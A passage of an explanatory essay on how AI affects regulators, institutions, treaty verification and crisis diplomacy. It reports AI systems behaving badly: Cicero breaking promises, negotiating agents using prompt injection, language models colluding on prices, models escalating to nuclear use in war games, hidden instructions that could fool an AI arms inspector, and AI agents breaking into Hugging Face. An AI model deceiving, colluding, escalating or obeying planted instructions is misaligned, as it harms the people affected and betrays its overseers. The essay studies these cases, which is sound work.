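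A firm with good software could use public inspection records to build its own version of the regulator's model. It could then test which changes to its reports would lower its score, and make those changes instead of fixing the problem. The OSHA study is mildly reassuring. Johnson and colleagues checked whether unusually many workplaces reported injury rates just below the level that would put them on an inspection list, and found no sign of it.

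But those employers would have had trouble cheating. OSHA changed the cutoffs most years, based them on injuries from two years earlier, and did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived. It also audited a random sample of the reports and fined companies heavily for false ones. A regulator that publishes a fixed formula and relies on unaudited reports should expect much more gaming, particularly once companies can use software to game the formula.

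Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with fairly simple software that recognised an official test and turned on a car's full pollution controls only then. It installed this software in about 11 million diesel cars. Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, found that emissions were higher outside the test by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. More analysis of the official test results would not have exposed the cheating, because the software had made those results look normal.

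The best defence against cheating is measurement that the company cannot predict, whether by a roadside sensor, a satellite or an unannounced inspector. Inspectors under arms-control treaties often have to negotiate such access, but a domestic regulator can usually demand it. The regulator also needs enough power over the company to act on the measurements. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering other explanations for its diesel cars' high emissions, and admitted cheating in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

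## Expertise, staffing and independence inside the state

California's air regulators could reject Volkswagen's explanations because they had engineers and a laboratory to retest the cars, and the legal power to keep new models off the market. An agency with neither the means to test the cars nor that legal power would have had to accept the company's explanations.

To act on a risk, an agency needs skilled staff, institutional memory, authority, money and independence from those it regulates. Frances Kelsey had most of these at the FDA in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide. She knew enough pharmacology to see that the safety data were thin. The law let her restart the 60-day review period whenever she found the application incomplete, and her superiors supported her when the company complained. The FDA never approved the drug as a sedative.

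Agencies can lose technical knowledge without noticing. In the 2000s, the US nuclear weapons agency needed more of a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and nearly everyone who knew the process had left. Relearning it took years and tens of millions of dollars. Engineers discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity that the first workers had not known about, so even complete records would have left it out.

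An agency short of money and staff can also lose its independence. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, partly because the agency had too few engineers. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### The case that AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the unusually strong claim that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", including the rule of law, universities and the press. They include chatbots, facial recognition and automated decision-making software among these systems. According to the summary by Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, most of the damage comes from AI working as intended, so preventing misuse would not be enough.

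The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Institutions last because people pass on expertise, make decisions that others can question, and build relationships with one another.
2. AI erodes expertise. It seems reliable, so staff hand over tasks and get less practice. When software replaces an experienced official, nobody learns the job from her. When the software is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the mistake.
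3. AI short-circuits decisions. A rule built into software is hard to see and hard to challenge. For example, a patient whose insurer uses AI to reject claims may never learn the reason. Software also has no career to risk by objecting, as whistleblowers do.
4. AI isolates people. They consult a flattering machine instead of a colleague who might disagree, and get worse at handling disagreement.
5. Institutions that rely on AI therefore stop adapting, lose the public's confidence and eventually fail.

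For the second premise, Hartzog and Silbey rely partly on a survey in which office workers said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. Researchers can get better evidence by measuring people's skills before and after they use AI, because people are poor judges of their own thinking.

The third premise is partly a matter of definition. If a decision is legitimate only when an accountable person has reasoned it through, software undermines legitimacy however well it performs. Whether software hides the rules is a factual question, and the answer varies by case. Dutch benefits officials received risk scores without explanations, but an agency can publish a scoring formula, unlike an inspector's hunch.

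Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI cannot take intellectual risks, because it has nothing to lose. This follows from what they mean by risk. They add that AI rarely produces original ideas, because it learns from the past, but this claim has become harder to defend now that AI models produce new mathematical proofs.

The evidence that AI isolates workers from one another is thin. The survey cited for it is about "workslop", careless AI output that creates work for colleagues. Of the workers who received it, 54% thought the sender less creative and 42% less trustworthy. This shows that bad work annoys people, but it is weak evidence of isolation.

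Hartzog and Silbey's conclusion is difficult to test because they count both AI's successes and its mistakes against AI. Staff lose skill when the software is right and have to fix its errors when it is wrong. Both can happen, but an institution fails only if these losses outweigh the gains, and Hartzog and Silbey don't measure the losses or the gains.

### Compared with what?

In an abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, writes that the critics he is answering seem to compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be. He thinks they should examine real institutions, including the problems that AI might reduce. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be no help at all. Similarly, for a chemicals office with hundreds of overdue reviews, the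 alternative to a fallible program may be another year's delay.

Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers in 2026 for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. He notes that Perlman disclosed using the chatbot Claude to draft much of his text. Horwitz thinks the question of comparison is "somewhat beside the point", because Hartzog and Silbey are right to look at the habits and hierarchy that hold institutions together. But he argues that those habits were already decaying before AI, which he sees as making the decay worse. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters revolted against the editor of the separate opinion section and the publisher gave in.

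Horwitz also suggests that the two sides use different standards of proof. Perlman wants to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use. Hartzog and Silbey are closer to the precautionary principle, which supports acting before the evidence is complete if the harm could be catastrophic and permanent. Precaution is harder to apply to a public agency than to a new chemical, because an agency that refuses useful software can also leave people exposed to a hazard.

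The argument also covers very different kinds of software. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but says its criticism really applies to current generative AI. With the EPA's model for choosing inspection sites, for example, an inspector still visits the plant and decides what is wrong.

Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson have proposed conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy: a named person stays accountable, staff can check that the system works, and officials keep it out of tasks where it would damage legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save money and time will gradually weaken such safeguards. Their prediction about management is plausible, but agencies could test it by tracking how often staff overrule the software over the years.

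### Skill after the software is switched off

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the system with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

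The study covered 1,443 examinations. The patients examined before and after differed in sex and use of sedation, and though the researchers adjusted for such differences, others may have remained. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other study that measured this loss of skill directly.

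A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
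|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than at the start. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result is evidence against a loss as large as the main Polish estimate, but a smaller loss is possible. The two studies also used different measures and software.

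Learning with AI may help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with the software later performed better, though the study included only six doctors.

How much lost skill matters depends on how often people work without the software. In a review of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Suppose a hospital gains those 8 points whenever the software is on and loses 6 whenever it is off. It will find more adenomas overall than before it adopted the software, unless the software is off for more than 57% of examinations. An agency in the same position would do well in ordinary years but badly if it lost the software during an emergency.

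Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on toxicologists or safety inspectors. An agency could run one fairly cheaply by having staff review a few old cases without AI every year and tracking how many of the known problems they find.

### Time saved in British ministries

The British government has published several trials of AI in office work. In the largest, 20,000 civil servants in 12 departments were given Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other programs. The government announced that they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year. In a separate trial, government programmers given AI coding assistants reported saving 56 minutes a day. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* notes the official warning that the savings might overlap between tasks and that optimism might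 have inflated them.

The Department for Work and Pensions used a stronger method, surveying 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 similar staff without it (DWP, 2026). After adjusting for differences such as grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But the department had not given out licences at random and had no measurements from before the trial.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, did more to detect wasted effort. Users kept a diary of their tasks. If they threw away what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss.

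| Trial | People | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government Copilot | 20,000 | 26 minutes a day | None |
| Government programmers | Not comparable with office staff | 56 minutes a day | Users' own estimates |
| DWP | 1,716 users who replied | 19 minutes a day | 2,535 staff without Copilot |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 licences, 32% diary response | Small savings on most tasks, with scheduling and making images slower | A few interviews and observed tasks |

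The business department found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. Some users reported that Copilot invented information, and staff did not consistently check its output. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that quality varied widely by task. The trial used 2024 versions of Copilot. Current models are much better, but that would not necessarily change what officials do with the 19 minutes saved.

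Measures of time saved also leave out rare, expensive errors. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a system that penalises welfare claimants. The report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte acknowledged using a language model. Chris Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, noticed the problem when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book she had not written. Officials had paid for outside expertise and evidently either could not tell that parts of the report were invented or did not check.

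### Staff and pay

Nineteen minutes is about 4% of a British civil servant's working day, so a team of 100 would gain the equivalent of about four people. Politicians can change staffing by much more than that. The EPA had 16,155 employees in January 2025, and that July it announced a 23% cut that would leave it with 12,448. It also announced it would close its research office. AI did not cause those cuts, and a modest gain in efficiency would not have made up for them.

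Governments have particular trouble hiring people who understand AI. In 2026 the salaries of most American civil servants were normally capped at $197,200. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's shares and options alone were worth an average of about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of around 4,000. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is one of the better-resourced public bodies. It has more than 100 technical staff and has advertised senior research jobs at up to £145,000. A parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that about half the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled.

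A food-safety agency can buy AI products as it buys microscopes, so it does not need to outbid OpenAI for researchers. But it needs a few people who can tell when a product does not work, and they can earn more at the companies that sell it. Public agencies do have some advantages in recruiting them, such as interesting data, legal powers and a purpose that many scientists care about.

In December 2025, the US government announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms, with pay of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Technology companies are partners in it and may hire the recruits afterwards. The scheme should bring in skills quickly, but people who leave after two years take most of what they have learned with them. Some may also be reluctant to annoy a company they hope to join.

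### Depending on a few suppliers

Agencies that cannot build AI systems have to buy access to them from companies. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google soon offered its own for 47 cents per agency. These were good prices for a trial, but an agency that rebuilds its work around a product may find it hard to refuse whatever price the company sets for the second year. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the country's market for cloud computing, on which most such tools run.

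Besides price, agencies that buy AI from a private company risk a dispute over how they may use it, as happened in early 2026. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop these limits, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave some of them six months to switch. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used mainly for companies linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

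Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

People disagree about who was in the wrong. The department argued that elected governments should decide how to use military tools within the law, and that a private company should not have a veto. Anthropic argued that its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI. The order also applied to agencies that had no part in the dispute. The FDA's assistant, Elsa, reportedly ran on Claude, so drug reviewers who relied on it could have lost it.

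An agency can protect itself by keeping its data and instructions in a form that works with several models, and by practising switching between them before it has to. Models that anyone can download and run offer more protection, because nobody can withdraw a copy the agency already has. The agency would then need engineers to run and secure it, which brings back the problem of pay.

### Lobbying and the race with China

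The lead industry protected its product largely by paying for the research on it. AI companies also pay for much of the research on their products, and government testers often depend on the companies for early access to models. In 2025, Meta also spent about $26 million lobbying the US federal government, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour more safeguards. The companies therefore do not all want the same rules, which gives legislators some room to choose, but the AI industry is funding both sides of the debate.

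Leading the Future resembles Fairshake, a fund that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, and he lost. He might have lost anyway, because he was a Democrat in a state that Trump won easily. But even without proof that the money caused his defeat, other legislators had reason to hesitate before criticising cryptocurrency.

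Companies and politicians often justify looser rules by pointing to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

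Abiri says the belief depends on three assumptions.

1. A lead lasts long enough to matter. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
2. Regulation slows companies down a lot. He argues that clear rules often help them by reducing uncertainty.
3. Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He expects the opposite, because dangerous capabilities spread to its rivals and to terrorists.

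His first reply could support the other side, since a government with a shrinking lead may decide it has to move faster. Much of the research behind his second reply concerns environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness, and AI rules could cost more or less than those did. The third assumption is weakest for biological weapons, since a pathogen released by a careless group could reach every country in the race.

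The argument about the AI race can also affect rules unrelated to AI's own dangers. In September 2025, the EPA began giving priority to reviews of new chemicals intended for data centres, as part of the administration's effort to speed up data centre construction. Because the agency already had a backlog, moving some chemicals forward makes others wait longer.

### A state that needs fewer people

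In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the state without a coup or a rebellion by machines. Governments serve citizens partly because of elections and laws, but also because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. People who do this work can strike, leak documents or refuse an order.

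If AI did most of the work people now do, a government could tax a few AI companies instead of millions of wages, and use software for policing and administration. Citizens might keep the vote but have less power to defend it. They would also be losing influence over the economy and culture, as companies needed fewer workers and AI produced more of what people read and watch. People can normally use political power to correct the economy, or economic power to resist the state, but both would be weakening.

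Oil-rich states offer the closest comparison, because they can fund themselves without taxing people much. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, using data covering many decades to show that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state's existing institutions may therefore matter more than where its money comes from, which is encouraging for established democracies but less so for weak ones.

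Critics of the disempowerment argument reply that citizens could have capable AI too. A tenant with a good AI adviser might challenge a ministry more effectively than she could today. Pensioners also have political power without doing paid work, since few politicians dare to cut pensions. But pensioners live alongside workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, so their example is not evidence of what would happen if the state needed hardly anyone.

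Some of the effect could appear much earlier inside agencies. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report an attack. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide also depended on one person's judgement. Software can refuse instructions too, but its developer decides which ones, and the quarrel over Claude was about that decision. If an agency replaces 50 reviewers with five who supervise a model, far fewer people will be able to object.

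The fiscal part of the argument is still far from describing current conditions. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government depends heavily on people having jobs. A sustained fall in that share would be an early sign of the change that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although a tax cut or higher tariffs could also cause the share to fall.

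## Treaties, verification and crisis diplomacy

Because a government needs another government's consent to inspect a factory abroad, international control of a hazard takes four steps.

1. Governments recognise that they share an interest in limiting it.
2. They bargain over the limits and over who will pay.
3. They check whether everyone is complying.
4. They respond to breaches, and to crises that nobody planned for.

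A breach of the Montreal Protocol shows how the later steps can work without AI. Countries had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Campaigners found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas, and in 2019 scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down, and emissions fell. The source had been hard to find because there were too few monitoring stations, a problem better software would not have fixed.

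### Agreeing that there is a problem

Governments are more likely to see a shared interest if they trust the same evidence. AI could help them produce joint assessments faster, but they may not trust the same AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) cites a test based on UN Security Council records in which language models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. A Russian delegate would have good reason to doubt a risk assessment from such a model.

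Answers about arms control also vary between models. Jensen and colleagues gave eight American and Chinese models 25 scenarios about whether a state should cooperate with an arms-control agreement. The answers differed significantly in 10 of the 28 pairs of models. Two governments that consult different models may therefore get different advice about whether a treaty is in their interest.

### Bargaining by machine

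Computers have helped treaty negotiators before. During the Law of the Sea talks in the 1970s, rich and poor countries disagreed about how much companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a model of a mine's finances. Its results suggested that a large upfront fee could make mining unprofitable, but also that companies could afford to pay more than the United States had claimed. Both sides changed their positions. They could do this without giving in to each other because neither had built the model.

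Language models can do much more of the bargaining themselves. In 2022, Meta described Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average. Its developers had tried to make it honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later found games in which it had made promises it did not intend to keep. The game is also very unlike a treaty that benefits every party, because one player's gain is usually another's loss.

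Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in 2025 in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, inserting instructions to the opposing model into the conversation. A foreign ministry that let AI agents negotiate would have to guard against this.

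These negotiations were about things like prices and contracts. A diplomat also has to persuade a parliament or an army at home, and nobody has shown that AI makes that easier. Mediation software such as the Habermas Machine has mostly been used with citizens who could not commit a country to anything.

The same tools may help parties collude. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. Sara Fish and colleagues later found that language models did the same, even when their instructions did not mention collusion. Between states, whether an agreement is cooperation or collusion often depends on who is left out. Software that helps two governments find a private bargain over fishing quotas could also help them divide up a poorer neighbour's fish.

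### Searching for violations

Governments already do much of their treaty verification from a distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists satellites that count missiles, radar that tracks missile tests, and a worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear explosions and samples the air for particles from them. The first American–Soviet arms treaties relied entirely on remote methods.

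AI can search this kind of data quickly, as researchers have shown in several fields.

- **Satellite images.** In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri used a neural network to look for anti-aircraft missile sites in 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. It took 42 minutes, about 80 times faster than people, with similar accuracy.
- **Ship tracking.** Fernando Paolo and colleagues (2024) compared ships in satellite images with the positions that ships broadcast. About three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data.
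- **Seismic signals.** Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues built a statistical system for the nuclear-test network that missed about 60% fewer events than its existing software.
- **Trade records.** Sundong Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a model on five years of one country's customs records. By choosing 1% of shipments to inspect, it would have recovered almost half of the revenue lost to fraud.

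All of these systems had many examples to learn from, but a secret weapons plant may not resemble anything in the training data. A smuggler of centrifuge parts also behaves differently from an importer who understates the price of shoes.

False alarms can also far outnumber real ones when violations are rare. Suppose a program checks 100,000 industrial sites, of which five are illegal. If it catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 250 will be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% still leaves about 25 false alarms for each real one. Analysts can dismiss many of these by looking at more images, but some will require a visit.

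Inspection visits take a lot of diplomatic effort to arrange. In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. It took months of negotiation and promises of food aid to get inspectors in, and they found empty tunnels. If a government demands such a visit every month, other countries will soon stop agreeing.

Even very accurate software can miss a concealed weapons programme. A laboratory growing anthrax can look the same from above as one making vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then made them on a huge scale, partly through an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors.

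### Inspecting without learning secrets

Countries often refuse inspections because an inspector could learn how their weapons work or steal a company's methods. Engineers have found ways for inspectors to answer one question without learning anything else. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the similar SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors could tell which missile was inside a closed canister by measuring the neutrons coming through it.

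In 2016, researchers at Princeton demonstrated a method that reveals even less. Suppose that when neutrons pass through a genuine warhead, 300 reach one detector and 700 reach another. The owner secretly preloads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 300. After a test on a matching warhead, both read 1,000. A fake that lets 500 neutrons reach the first detector would make it read 1,200. The inspector sees only whether the totals are right and never learns the original counts. To discourage tampering, the inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with which warhead. The researchers tested the idea on patterns of metal cubes instead of real warheads.

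An AI inspector could in principle apply the same idea to messier evidence, such as a laboratory's camera footage and order books. Both governments would examine the software and agree on the question, perhaps "Has this laboratory grown any organism on the banned list?" They would install the software on a sealed computer, let the host feed in its records, take out only the yes-or-no answer, and erase the rest. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss this kind of automated arms inspection on a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation. It is still a design, and no rival governments have publicly tried it.

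The host could feed the machine false records, or hide instructions in them for the model to answer "no". Each government would also worry that the other had tampered with the software or the chips. Enough yes-or-no answers can also leak secrets, since 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish among a million possibilities. The two sides would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, and allow surprise visits to check that the records were real.

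### Simulated wars

Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports 150 simulations with five models. In each, one model played eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over a simulation.

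Most models rarely launched nuclear attacks. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2.0's. They made up 7% of the actions of a GPT-4 version without the usual safety training. That version is unlike the chatbots people use, but Rivera and colleagues note that safety training can be fairly easy to undo.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model. When they told it to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped launching nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict the use of such models in national security were premature. But they tested only one model, and even with the new instruction, the crisis was worse at the end of the game than it had been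 on average.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another or themselves, over 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland.

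| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In two games, GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war without choosing it. The game included random accidents that made some actions more extreme than the player intended, and the opponent was not told when this happened. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions or forms of surrender.

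The rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some prompts also told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that had them. No people played the game, so the results don't show whether human leaders would have done better under the same rules.

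Jensen and colleagues asked many more questions and did not run a continuing game. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, varied the country and wording, and repeated each question five times. Each model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in between 8% and 23% of its answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended an attack more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

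The number of decisions in Payne's games can explain part of the gap between that figure and his. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from different models and from rules that rewarded escalation.

The answers were also unstable, and matched across all five repetitions on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which might reflect a sensible view of its strategy or just what people write about it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of the prompt affects the recommendations, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned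 in Japanese.

Simulations are therefore weak evidence of how likely a war is. But they show that a model can seem restrained in one test and aggressive in another, so a ministry can't rely on a single test when deciding whether to use a model as an adviser.

### Less time and false voices

The telegraph left governments less time to think in July 1914, and AI could do the same. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy had six days between learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a blockade. Several of his advisers wanted an air strike at first. If one side's software can propose targets within minutes, the other may feel it does not have time for six days of meetings. The risk exists even if people make every final decision, because a tired commander with two minutes left may approve the software's proposal without questioning it.

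Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If software takes ten minutes instead of five hours to establish that a radar signal is a flock of birds, officials can use the saved time to think or make phone calls. Whether they do depends on what they expect the other side to be doing.

Forged messages are most dangerous when there is no time to check them. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. That caller did not need AI, but in 2025 someone used it to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts failed.

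Governments can protect themselves with dedicated lines and codes agreed in advance, but these work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States announced that it and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and China as saying "in November". The two governments also used different terms, since Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

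InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the American announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents gave no starting date. The announcement also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

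An incident in July shows why company reporting matters. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The attack ended on 13 July, but according to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government might have had nothing to tell the Chinese government for a week.

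Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

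Trump and Xi's reported understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions is vague. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first applies it to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military operations, which would exclude many drone strikes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xi's reported remarks were more general. He said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

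The presidents evidently discussed AI in November, so either government could say that the promised exchange took place. By late November, however, neither appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or said that the incident channel was working. They may have held a session and got the channel working without announcing either.

Verifying the military promise would be harder than setting up a phone line. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can yet verify that an advanced model would avoid catastrophic escalation in military use, either.

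### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel could help governments agree on the facts, as scientific assessments did for ozone. But it can't set rules, and its mandate excludes military uses. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately in Geneva, where they decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to conclude one by the end of 2026.

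The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) already uses AI to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, in satellite images, and alerts the governments and companies responsible. In 2025 it reported that it had sent more than 3,500 alerts and that the response rate had risen from 1% to 12% in a year. The Montreal Protocol's members could restrict trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty, but UNEP has no comparable penalty for ignoring an alert.

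## Measuring a country's capacity to handle catastrophes

UNEP can count how many of its methane alerts get a response. Measuring how well a whole country would handle a catastrophe is much harder, because catastrophes are rare and seldom alike. Researchers usually score each country on whether it has things that ought to help, such as laboratories, emergency plans and stockpiles, but they can't check the scores properly until a catastrophe happens.

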